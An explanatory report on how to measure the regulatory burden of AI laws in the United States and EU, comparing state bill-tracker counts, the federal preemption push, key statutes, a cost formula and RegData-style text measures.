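# Measuring the regulatory burden of AI rules: bill counts, legal text, cost estimates, surveys and company behavior

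## What regulatory burden means and which AI rules are in dispute

Regulatory burden is the money and staff time that those covered by a rule spend on complying, the delays it causes, and the products they change or drop because of it. The burden of artificial intelligence (AI) rules became a subject of national debate in the United States in 2025. State legislatures were writing AI laws, Congress had passed no general one, and a company that sells across the country has to follow every state's law. The most often proposed remedy is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters of preemption have often described the burden with a single number, the count of AI bills introduced in the states.

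### From the bill count to preemption

In May 2025, Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, counted a thousand bills in just over four months, almost eight a day, the vast majority of them state bills. They urged Congress to preempt state AI rules or at least pause new ones. Within days the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 30 to 24 for a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Brett Guthrie, the committee's Republican chair, called the measure necessary to resolve a patchwork of state rules, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025), which also gave a lower count of nearly 600 bills. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, said the committee wrote the moratorium because over a thousand bills had fragmented the legal landscape. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to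 the Center for American Progress, and Congress passed the budget act without it.

In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill. On December 11 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it Trump objected to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. The order contains no bill count, but the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives a figure of "over 1,000 different AI bills." David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, repeated that figure at the signing and added that more than 100 of the bills had already passed, according to Tech Policy Press'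 *Trump signs executive order to combat state AI regulation*.

In March 2026 the administration sent Congress a legislative framework, a short set of recommendations for a national AI law. The White House's announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), still described state laws as a patchwork but no longer gave the number of bills. In the framework, as quoted in Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026), the administration asked Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens" and to set one national standard in place of "fifty discordant ones." Fifty is the number of possible state legal regimes and, like the earlier count of a thousand bills, does not measure cost.

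Words like "undue" and "onerous" have practical consequences. The executive order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to identify onerous state AI laws, and states with such laws were to lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. The order does not use a cost test to define "onerous." It required Commerce to list, at a minimum, laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) noted that Commerce missed the deadline. The threat to broadband money still led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills that session.

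As of early December 2026, no preemption statute exists. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), there are only the order, the framework, and a policy statement on which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment in July. Under the FTC's theory, federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

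Congress has moved away from broad preemption. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In November Trahan issued a revised version of their bill, the FRONTIER Act, with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious federal bills on advanced AI by December 4 in *The strongest AI bills yet*, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. Democrats take control of the House in January. For now companies must comply with whatever the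 states have enacted.

### The parts of a burden

Compliance cost is the part of the regulatory burden that comes from spending on staff, lawyers, audits and software to meet a rule's requirements. Companies spend some of this money only once, to read the law, work out which of their systems it covers, write policies and build record-keeping tools. The rest recurs with every audit, report and round of staff training. A first-year estimate will overstate what the rule costs in its fifth year because it includes the set-up work.

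Delay doesn't appear in a compliance budget. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told senators in May 2025 that complying with 50 sets of rules "will slow us down," in testimony that Frazier and Thierer quote. If a company holds back a product for three months while lawyers review it, the company loses three months of sales and perhaps its lead over a competitor. It may also ship the product without one feature, or stay out of a state or country altogether. The company then loses profit, and its customers go without the product or feature. The customers' loss isn't part of the company's own burden, but a full assessment of the rule should include it.

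Legal uncertainty is harder to classify. Frazier and Thierer object to open-ended terms in state bills, such as "reasonable care" and "consequential decisions," arguing that nobody yet knows what they require of an AI developer. A company facing such terms might hire more lawyers, do more than the law requires, delay a product or withdraw it. Each of these responses already counts as a compliance cost, a delay or a forgone product, so an analyst who lists uncertainty separately will probably count some of it twice. The only part not yet counted is the risk of being sued despite an honest effort to comply. A company can price that risk roughly by multiplying the chance of a suit by its likely cost, and treat it as another compliance cost.

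Companies would spend much of what they spend on a regulated activity even without the rule, and that part is not burden. Suppose a developer (a company that builds an AI model or system) spends $2 million a year testing its models for dangerous abilities, and a new law makes such testing compulsory. If the company would have spent $1.8 million anyway, the incremental cost of the law is $200,000, a tenth of the total cost of testing. Opponents of a rule have reason to quote the total, while supporters have reason to assume that companies would have done nearly everything unprompted. The right figure depends on what the company would have done without the rule, which nobody observes.

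When several states regulate AI, the baseline includes the other states' laws. A company that has written a safety plan for one state can meet an identical duty in a second for little more than the cost of another filing. If the second state requires a different plan, complying there costs almost as much as it did in the first. Frazier and Thierer warned that if a handful of states passed equivalents of New York's bill, as it stood in May 2025, AI labs would need different auditors in different states to evaluate them on different metrics. Whether a patchwork of state laws is costly depends on how much the laws differ, and the number of laws is weak evidence of that.

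Company size matters as well. A fixed compliance cost hardly grows with the company, while a variable cost rises with its staff, its users or the number of AI systems it runs. Take a legal review and a set of written policies that cost $100,000 at any company:

| | 10-person company | 10,000-person company |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost per employee | $10,000 | $10 |
| Share of payroll, at $150,000 per employee | 6.7% | 0.0067% |

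A training course priced at $200 per person would weigh equally on both. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) relies on fixed costs in arguing that large firms may be able to absorb the expense of inconsistent state rules but small firms and new entrants cannot. Fixed costs support that argument where a law applies to small companies. They give much less support to the case against laws whose main duties apply only to very large developers, which include the best-known safety laws.

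### A formula, and what a bill count leaves out of it

These pieces fit into one expression:

B = Σᵢ Σⱼ ΔCᵢⱼ + D + F

B is the burden of a rule, i indexes the companies it covers, and j indexes its obligations, such as publishing a report or commissioning an audit. ΔCᵢⱼ is the incremental cost of obligation j to company i, which is what the company spends with the rule in force minus what it would have spent without it, given the other laws it already follows. D is the cost of delay, and F is the value of the products and markets companies give up because of the rule. Both are totals across the covered companies and exclude delays and losses that would have happened anyway. One-time costs have to be spread over the years in which the rule applies before they are added to annual costs.

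A count of bills doesn't measure how many companies each bill would cover, how many obligations it would create, what they would cost, or whether anything would ship later as a result. It also mixes proposals with law, and bills that fail create no obligations. A single statute that costs 5,000 companies $100,000 each imposes a burden of $500 million, before counting any delay. The Consumer Federation of America made a similar point in 2025 with a tracker limited to general rules for private companies, which listed 56 bills, six of which had passed.

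Pending bills cost companies money because they pay people to follow the bills and sometimes to fight them. Richards lists lobbyists as well as lawyers among the expenses that varying state laws force on small businesses. Pending bills may also make investors hesitate. For most companies, though, following and fighting bills probably costs much less than complying with a demanding law.

The formula also separates a rule's total cost to companies from its effect on the pace of AI development, which people tend to merge in political arguments. A rule on hiring software may impose modest costs on tens of thousands of deployers, companies that use an AI system in their business or service. Those costs may add up to a large B even if the rule doesn't delay any new AI model. A safety rule for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, covers very few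 firms, so its first term will be small in national terms and B will depend almost entirely on D. Whether safety regulation slows AI development is therefore a question about D for those few companies, and it can't be answered with a figure for the total burden of state AI laws.

Burden also excludes the harm a rule prevents, so a costly rule may still be worth having. A $500 million burden is justified if the rule averts $2 billion in expected losses, but even a $1 million burden is wasted if the rule averts nothing. When Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, EPIC objected that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements," as Broadband Breakfast reported. Removing them counts as a gain if only burden is measured, but whether it was a good decision depends on the harm they would have prevented.

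### Five laws that recur in the debate

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report such risks.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) places similar duties on frontier developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the state amended it on March 27, 2026, according to AlgeriaTech (2026). The duties take effect on January 1, 2027.

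The Colorado AI Act of 2024 was the first broad state law on AI in decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but Colorado postponed it and then, on May 14, 2026, replaced it with a law that mainly requires notices. Cost estimates for "the Colorado AI Act" from before May 2026 therefore concern duties that no company had to meet. The state's attorney general proposed rules to implement the new law on August 11, as the law firm Proskauer noted.

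California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025 under the state's consumer privacy law. From January 1, 2027, a business that uses automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as those on employment, credit or housing, must tell them beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. These rules apply to deployers in every sector, so they cover far more companies than SB 53 does.

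The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of the five. It bans a few practices, regulates "high-risk" uses in detail, and sets separate duties for companies that supply general-purpose models. It entered into force in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. In 2026 the EU passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the rules for high-risk uses, the most expensive part for most companies.

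| Part of the EU AI Act | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2, 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | unchanged |
| European Commission's power to fine suppliers of those models | August 2, 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

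Until December 2027, any figure for the cost of the high-risk duties is either a forecast or a record of early preparation. The duties on general-purpose models have applied for more than a year, so researchers can already study how companies responded to them.

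## Counting bills and laws

The figure of a thousand state AI bills comes from trackers, which are databases of legislation that consultancies, universities and advocacy groups keep for their own purposes. These organizations search state bills for terms such as "artificial intelligence," decide which results to keep, and follow each bill until it passes or fails. Their totals for 2025 range from 56 bills to 1,208, mostly because they make different decisions about which bills to include.

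### How trackers reach different totals

MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for hundreds of clients, publishes one of the most quoted counts. Its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counted 1,136 AI-related bills introduced by November 21, 2025. The firm merges lists it keeps for clients with different interests, so its definition of "AI-related" is broad. The definition covers generative AI, self-driving cars, facial recognition, study committees and budget items that pay for AI education. It also covers "right to compute" bills, which restrict the government's power to limit private computing, so the total includes bills that would loosen regulation as well as bills that would tighten it.

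*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report for the data privacy nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, counts 210 bills in 42 states that could affect companies building or using AI. It excludes bills that mention AI only in passing or update criminal statutes, as well as bills on elections, housing, agriculture and public education. About 30 percent of the 210 concern government use of AI and were included because they could bind companies that sell to agencies. The other roughly 150 bills are aimed directly at industry.

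A narrow filter can also leave out real obligations. In 2025, New York passed a law against software that helps landlords coordinate rents, and MultiState lists it among the laws that bind private companies. The Future of Privacy Forum excludes housing bills from its count, which would leave out most measures of that type.

Duplicate bills inflate the count of proposals more than the count of laws. In New York and several other states, lawmakers often introduce the same bill in both chambers to pass one law. MultiState counts a New York pair as two bills when introduced and one law when passed, which makes the passage rate look lower than it is.

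Adding the 2025 and 2026 bill totals together causes a similar problem, because it counts some proposals twice. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, 44 states began the second year of a two-year session in 2026, and 23 of them let unfinished bills carry over. A database of bills "active" in a given year will count a carried-over bill in both years. In the other 21 states, the sponsor has to refile an unfinished bill as a new bill, which is then counted separately.

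*Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), a Consumer Federation of America analysis, relied on the Vanderbilt AI Law Lab's database of active bills. The database held 1,065 bills for 2025, of which governors had signed 219 by August 11. By late November, MultiState had counted more bills but far fewer laws. One likely reason for the difference is that a broad text search picks up long budget acts, which usually pass and may mention AI on a single page.

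Three other counts fall in the middle of the range. The Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, tracked nearly 600 bills and 73 laws through late October. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted 589 bills aimed at the private sector, up from 86 in 2023, according to *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted only laws and found 159 on AI and another 37 on data centers, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* by the center's director, Babwah Brennen (2026).

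| Count for 2025 | What it includes | Bills | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, full year | Anything AI-related | 1,208 | 145 |
| MultiState, to November 21 | Anything AI-related | 1,136 | 136 |
| Vanderbilt, to August 11 | AI bills active in 2025 | 1,065 | 219 |
| Transparency Coalition, to late October | AI-related bills | nearly 600 | 73 |
| NCSL | Private-sector AI bills | 589 | not given |
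| Gluck and colleagues, to October | Bills that could affect private companies | 210 | 20, nine of them awaiting a governor's decision |
| IAPP, to July | General rules for private organizations | 56 | 6 |
| New York University, full year | AI laws, without data centers | not given | 159 |

NCSL and the Future of Privacy Forum both try to count bills that matter to private companies, yet one total is almost three times the other. A year-to-year change in the count is informative only if both years' figures come from the same tracker.

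### The 2026 totals

Lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI-related bills in the 2026 sessions, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups. David Sacks had put the year's total at 1,200 that spring, as quoted in Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026). MultiState's final total for 2025 was almost exactly 1,200, so Sacks may have been citing the previous year's number.

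Fewer AI laws were enacted in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, even though the number of bills rose. Babwah Brennen counted 109 laws enacted by July 1, 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. Twenty-nine states had passed at least one, down from 39. Another 38 laws followed in the second half of 2025, and a similar number in the second half of 2026 would bring that year's total to just under 150. California has since added several on chatbots and digital replicas of people.

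Babwah Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws and moved lawmakers toward subjects that the president's order spared, such as child safety. The evidence for that explanation is weak, because the states that held back did not differ clearly from the others in party control or in how much broadband money they stood to lose. Using the number of bills to measure burden would make 2026 look much heavier than 2025, even though slightly fewer laws passed.

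### From 1,136 bills to 26 laws

Of the 1,136 bills that MultiState had counted by late November 2025, 136 (12 percent) became law. Its analysts read these laws and found that 26 contained mandates, meaning specific duties on a private developer or deployer of AI.

| What the 136 laws do | Laws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the making or sharing of deepfakes | 65 | 48% |
| Bind only public agencies | 19 | 14% |
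| Impose no mandate, for example by creating a task force | 26 | 19% |
| Impose mandates on private developers or deployers | 26 | 19% |

The 26 laws equal 2.3 percent of the bills introduced. The share of proposals that were regulatory was higher, because many of the thousand bills that failed would also have imposed duties on companies. MultiState sorted only the laws, so its count leaves those bills out.

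The 26 laws have little in common. They include SB 53, California's safety law for frontier developers, and a law requiring food delivery platforms to let customers reach a human being. An Oregon law bars anything that isn't human from using certain nursing titles. Utah's law keeps a 2024 disclosure law in effect longer. New Mexico's requires the state board of nursing to write standards, so any cost will depend on what the board decides. MultiState left out a Texas law that gives websites 72 hours to remove sexual deepfakes after a request, even though MultiState describes that law as a mandate. Another reader could reasonably count somewhat more or fewer than 26.

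For *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"* (2025), Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read through the bills behind that claim and other people's analyses of them. Roughly 40 percent of the bills did not seem to be about AI. About 90 percent of the rest did not seem to impose specific requirements on AI developers. Around 80 percent of state bills never become law. At these rates, about 600 of 1,000 bills would concern AI, 60 of those would impose specific requirements on AI developers, and 12 of those 60 would become law.

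MultiState's list is a rough check on the last of those numbers, 12. Ten of the 26 laws are in its two groups for developers. The two counts are close partly by luck, because Adler's passage rate of 20 percent is well above MultiState's 12 percent.

Adler also estimated how many bills matter to frontier development, and wrote that more than "40 or so" in a year would be surprising. That figure is an upper limit, and most of those bills would also fail. Both it and the percentages are one person's judgment, and the percentages are round numbers hedged with words like "seem". The percentages also apply only to developers, so a bill that requires hospitals or insurers to audit their AI tools would fall into Adler's 90 percent even though it might cost many deployers money.

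Students at the University of Florida sorted bills from a preliminary set of NCSL data by theme for the Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026). The largest theme was governance of the public sector, with 223 bills, followed by consumer protection with 113, transparency and labeling with 91, child safety with 72, and biometrics and deepfakes with 64. *More than 1000 AI bills later*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, notes that the consumer protection bills mostly built on existing law against unfair or deceptive practices. A company that already complies with that law would have less to change than under a new code written for AI.

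In the same data, the number of bills a state considers is a poor predictor of the number of laws it passes. New York lawmakers considered 76 bills on the five themes and passed relatively few, according to AEI. Texas lawmakers considered 41 and passed more than a quarter. Winters and Weiland found the same pattern nationally, with states that Trump won in 2024 producing 42 percent of the bills but 62 percent of the laws.

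### Why "regulatory" can mean most bills or very few

Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* sorts 276 AI-related laws enacted between 2023 and 2025, collected from the public data of NCSL and MultiState. Hayden wrote it for the Institute for Family Studies, which favors letting states protect children and consumers from AI products. Only 33 of the laws (12 percent), passed by 12 states, contained rules specific to developers or deployers. The other laws include 43 with budget items, some for forecasting wildfires or controlling invasive species.

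Langehennig and Roney (2026) reached a seemingly opposite result in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*. From about 1.45 million state bills, they used two tiers of keywords, checked against NCSL's database, to identify 3,124 that were very likely about AI. A large language model labeled each bill as regulatory, promotional or procedural, and people validated its labels. Of these bills, 61.7 percent were regulatory and one in four was purely procedural, creating a task force, study or report. By subtraction, about 13 percent were promotional.

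Hayden counted laws while Langehennig and Roney counted bills, but their different definitions of regulation probably matter more. Langehennig and Roney used only three labels, so a bill that makes it a crime to distribute a sexual deepfake has to be labeled regulatory, because it neither promotes AI nor orders a study. A limit on how the police use facial recognition would most naturally get the same label. Hayden's 12 percent includes such laws only if they contain rules specific to AI developers or deployers.

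How many of MultiState's 136 laws count as regulatory depends on the definition. If "regulatory" means any law that restricts somebody, the deepfake laws, public-sector mandates and private-sector mandates all qualify, for a total of 110 laws, or 81 percent. If it means a law that puts a specific duty on a private developer or deployer, 26 laws qualify, or 19 percent.

The narrow definition is much better for estimating what companies spend. A deepfake law that punishes only the person who made the image costs an AI company little. But the narrow definition misses some costs. For example, a state agency that must audit its AI tools will probably ask the vendor to do some of the work.

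Trackers that use the narrow definition still disagree about which laws meet it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists 27 state laws from 2023 to 2025 with direct or indirect implications for private developers and deployers. Hayden's total of 33 is close, but those laws come from 12 states, while the Forum's come from 14. MultiState lists 26 laws from 13 states in 2025 alone, so Hayden's three-year list must omit at least one of them.

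Hayden's coding supports the claim that states have similar concerns, but not Hayden's conclusion that their laws form a consensus rather than a patchwork. States that share a concern about children and chatbots can still require different products. For example, Hayden notes that Texas requires age checks on websites that can generate sexual material, while the chatbot laws of California and New Hampshire don't require them. Sorting laws by topic can't show whether one compliance program would satisfy several states.

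### What the count gets right

People who cite the total can reasonably argue that bills matter before they pass. Nobody knows in January which two dozen of a thousand bills will bind companies in December, so somebody has to review them all. MultiState has hundreds of clients who pay for that service.

The cost of monitoring AI bills is modest. Suppose a lawyer needs 15 minutes to screen each of 1,500 bills and four hours to analyze each of the 200 that could bind a company. The work takes 1,175 hours and, at $300 an hour, costs about $350,000. A tracking firm with 300 clients can do it once and divide the cost among them, at less than $1,200 each. About two-thirds of the hours go to the 200 bills that could bind a company, so even the cost of monitoring depends more on what the bills contain than on how many there are. Lobbying costs more, but companies lobby on the bills that threaten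 them.

Uncertainty is the more serious complaint. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that inconsistent state definitions and enforcement standards can raise costs and hold back new technology (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). The announcement gives no bill total or cost figure, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

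Bills change a great deal as they move through a legislature, which makes planning hard. Texas lawmakers introduced a broad AI bill in 2025 and then removed many of its duties on private companies before passing it. Connecticut's Senate narrowed a broad bill on high-risk AI to one mainly about transparency, which still failed. A company that prepared for either bill as introduced would have wasted money on requirements that never became law.

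A company has little reason to change its plans for a bill that never gets a hearing. Among the 2025 bills on high-risk AI and automated decisions that Gluck and colleagues tracked, 19 never moved past introduction and only five advanced beyond one chamber. Counting bills that have passed one chamber would reflect uncertainty better than counting introductions.

Supporters of preemption also argue, often correctly, that a law in one large state can bind companies everywhere. A frontier developer can't easily train one model for California and another for Ohio, and it will probably write a single safety framework that satisfies the strictest state. Engine reports that OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill on frontier safety and described the process as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set the standard for the country.

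But if one state's law sets the national standard, similar laws in other states add little to the burden. The Illinois bill follows the transparency requirements of California and New York and adds mandatory outside audits from 2028. For a developer that already complies in those two states, the added cost is mostly the audit. The argument about national reach therefore supports studying the strictest law closely rather than adding up all the others.

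Dean Ball's change of view is harder to dismiss because it weakened the case for broad preemption, which he supports. Ball is a former White House technology official who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional. In *What's up with the States?*, published there in 2025, he called the figure of 1,000 bills accurate but wrote that the vast majority were no cause for concern and that only "several dozen" were substantively regulatory.

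In *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (Hyperdimensional, January 2026), Ball wrote that there were now too many substantive bills for one person to cover carefully. One New York bill would have required developers of generative AI to post the web address of every source of their training data. Another would have required insurers to submit the algorithms and training data of the AI systems they use to judge medical necessity, which an insurer using OpenAI's model probably could not do. Ball also found that bills on the same subject took several different approaches, many with effects beyond the state's borders.

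Ball gave no count, and wrote two weeks into the year about bills as introduced. The results so far are mixed. Tennessee passed one of the bills that alarmed Ball most, according to Engine. The law makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to do things such as provide emotional support, and it lets individuals sue for $150,000. For a company that builds chatbots, that one law could matter more than dozens of others. But Babwah Brennen reports a near-total collapse of broad rules against algorithmic discrimination, which Ball had also criticized. More than 100 bills on companion chatbots had produced 14 laws by July. Most of those laws build on the 2025 laws of California and New York, though the parties still disagree about age verification.

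Ball's account, which is based on reading the bills, is a good reason to think that substantive proposals became more common in 2026. The total number of bills, which had already exceeded 1,000 in 2025, does not show this change.

### Colorado's law that never applied

Counting laws instead of bills excludes failed proposals, but it still treats every law as a burden from the day it passes. The Colorado AI Act shows how misleading that can be. According to Ball, lawmakers in nearly 20 states had introduced bills based on its template by early 2025. None of those states enacted such a bill that year.

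Colorado's legislators tried to narrow their own act in a special session in 2025 but agreed only to delay its start to June 30, 2026. Opponents then challenged the act in federal court, the Justice Department joined the suit, and a court order paused enforcement. In May 2026 the state passed a replacement, SB 189. According to Engine, it drops the duty of care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments. SB 189 takes effect in January 2027, and only the attorney general can enforce it.

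A tracker that records every enacted AI bill would count the original Colorado act in 2024, its delay in 2025 and its replacement in 2026 as three laws. No company had to meet any of the act's duties during that period, and both the delay and the replacement reduced the expected burden. Lists of laws also go out of date quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum's resource on enacted laws still gives June 30, 2026 as the Colorado act's effective date.

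Recording the burden as zero would also be wrong. A deployer that began impact assessments in 2025 to meet the deadline paid for work the state no longer requires, although some of it may be useful under other laws. A count of laws in force would miss that spending, and a count of enacted laws would include the original act as if it had taken full effect. Measuring the spending would require asking companies about it.

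### The Commerce Department's list

The president ordered the Commerce Department to produce a list of onerous state AI laws, which would have been an official count. Commerce missed the March 2026 deadline, and there is no sign that it has published the list since.

The order's criteria concern what a law makes companies do or say. Commerce was to identify laws that require companies to alter truthful outputs, compel unconstitutional disclosures, or conflict with the administration's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It could also name state laws that promote innovation, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) noted. The criteria include no cost test, so Commerce could list a cheap disclosure rule on constitutional grounds but might not list an expensive audit rule.

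The list was also meant to identify laws for Commerce to refer to a Justice Department task force, which would challenge them in court, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). The task force had existed since January 9 but had filed no suits by early March, partly because it was waiting for the list. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that in June the White House gave no indication that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order. But the Justice Department had by then joined the existing case against Colorado.

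The order names only Colorado's law as an example, and LawAI, a legal research group, presumed that the list would include it. Colorado repealed the law two months after the deadline, but an administration proposal in July still cited it, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

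## Measuring burden from the text of laws and company reports

A count of laws gives a one-paragraph disclosure rule the same weight as a long safety statute. Economists who study older kinds of regulation have tried to address this by counting the commands in a legal text. Other researchers compare the wording of different laws to see how much they overlap, which is more relevant to the complaint that AI rules form a patchwork. Still others search company reports for mentions of regulation.

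### How RegData counts restrictions

The best-known count of commands is RegData, a database from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin (2014) present it as an improvement on counting pages in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, which also carries meeting notices, economic analyses and occasionally hundreds of blank pages. RegData's program searches the Code of Federal Regulations, the annual collection of all federal regulations, for "shall," "must," "may not," "required" and "prohibited," and counts each occurrence as one restriction. The total, known as the restriction count, rose from 830,000 in 1997 to about 1 million in 2012.

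The next step is to estimate which industries each passage concerns, because the code is not arranged by industry. A shipowner, for example, may have to follow rules filed under shipping, navigation and transportation. Early versions of RegData searched for words from official industry names, which worked badly for an industry called "Information." Since version 2.1 a machine-learning program has done this job. The makers trained it on thousands of documents that they knew to be about particular industries, according to QuantGov's *The History of RegData*, from the project that publishes the data. An industry's score is then

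rᵢ = Σₚ aᵢₚRₚ

where Rₚ is the number of restrictions in part p of the code and aᵢₚ is the estimated relevance of that part to industry i. A part with 200 restrictions and a relevance of 0.3 to oil and gas adds 60 to the score for oil and gas. The latest version, QuantGov's RegData 6.0, covers 1970 to 2025.

RegData would miss most of the AI laws in dispute because it covers the regulations that agencies write, not the statutes that legislatures pass. The state version also leaves out statutes. The Mercatus Center's *Quantifying Regulation in US States* counts almost 396,000 restrictions in California's regulations and almost 44,000 in South Dakota's, from text collected between 2015 and 2019. An updated count would include the rules on automated decisions that California's privacy regulator adopted, but not SB 53, which is a statute.

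A researcher could run the same program on statutes, but the result would depend heavily on drafting style. SB 53 uses a single "shall" to introduce the ten topics that a developer's safety framework must cover. RegData began counting obligations inside lists in version 4.0, so this passage could score about one under an earlier version and about ten under a newer one. Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin also found that restriction counts closely track word counts, with a correlation of 0.94 across the code's broad subject divisions. They left open whether restrictions are the better measure.

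### When deregulation looks like regulation

Suppose a state law reads, "A developer must test each AI model before release and must publish the results." The clause contains two restrictions. If it covers 100 developers and each spends $50,000 a year complying, the burden is $5 million a year. Adding an exemption can raise the number of restrictions, even though its purpose is to reduce the burden.

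The legislature then adds three sentences: "This section shall not apply to a developer with annual revenue below $500 million. An exempt developer must keep a record of its revenue. The attorney general may not demand other proof." The restriction count rises from two to five. The new "shall" exempts some companies and the "may not" restricts the attorney general, but the program counts both like any other restriction. If 90 of the 100 developers qualify for the exemption and spend $500 each on records, the burden falls by almost 90 percent, to $545,000, despite the higher count.

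Oil and gas extraction provides a real-world test of text-based measures. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 exempted most hydraulic fracturing from regulation by the Environmental Protection Agency, preempted some state and local rules, and simplified environmental reviews of drilling leases. *Measuring Regulation* (Simkovic and Zhang, 2019) compared oil and gas extraction with three industries that buy a lot of its output: petroleum products, gas distribution and basic chemicals. RegData showed regulation of oil and gas extraction increasing after the act, while the paper's own measure, based on what companies pay staff to do regulatory work, fell.

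Simkovic and Zhang have an interest in the result, since they built the rival measure, and part of RegData's failure comes from its coverage, because the federal code doesn't get shorter when Congress preempts a state rule. But they found similar problems in other cases. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the government tightened offshore drilling rules, yet RegData's increase for oil and gas was no different from its increase for the comparison industries. After the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 overhaul of financial regulation, RegData correctly rose more for finance than for real estate, but it also rose sharply for insurers, which the act barely affected.

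The *Deregulation Data Documentation* (2020) from QuantGov, which produces RegData, acknowledges that RegData doesn't by itself identify deregulatory text, and offers a separate dataset for that purpose, drawn from the Federal Register. Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin had proposed checking RegData against known episodes of deregulation, but the most prominent American ones happened before 1997, the first year their data then covered.

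Some evidence also suggests that restriction counts are informative. Simkovic and Zhang found that the count correlates positively with their labor-based measure, both across industries and within the same industry over time. Coffey and McLaughlin report in *Regulation and Economic Growth* that regulation in British Columbia shrank by about 36 percent under the government elected in 2001, which had set out to cut the number of requirements. A restriction count works reasonably well when a government deregulates by repealing rules, but it fails when the government writes exemptions instead, as legislators have often done to soften AI bills.

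### Growth estimates that rest on the count

Several estimates of regulation's effect on economic growth depend on RegData. In the best known, Coffey and colleagues (2020) found that federal regulations added since 1980 reduced American growth by an average of 0.8 percentage points a year through 2012, which implies that the economy of 2012 would have been 25 percent larger without them. The America First Policy Institute (2025), a think tank close to the Trump administration, extended the 0.8-point reduction to 2035 and estimated $166.9 trillion in lost output over ten years. It is hard to believe that the economy of 2026 would be about 40 percent larger if federal regulation had stayed at its 1980 level, as that rate implies.

 

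Estimates for smaller places are similar in size. Coffey and McLaughlin found that a 1 percent increase in British Columbia's stock of regulations was associated with annual growth 0.028 percentage points lower, so a 36 percent cut would add about one point. For American states, McLaughlin and Wong estimated that 10 percent more restrictions lowers growth by 0.37 points, according to *McLaughlin's "The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth"*, from the Cicero Institute. The British Columbia estimate implies a reduction of 0.28 points for a 10 percent increase. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because McLaughlin co-wrote both studies and both count regulation in much the same way.

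Errors in RegData's measure can make these estimates of regulation's harm too low or too high, so the oil and gas test does not show that they are too high. If an exemption helps an industry grow while RegData records more regulation, the estimated harm will be too small. If the code gets longer for harmless reasons while growth slows for unrelated ones, the estimate could include a slowdown that regulation did not cause. Nobody has shown whether the errors overstate or understate the harm on balance.

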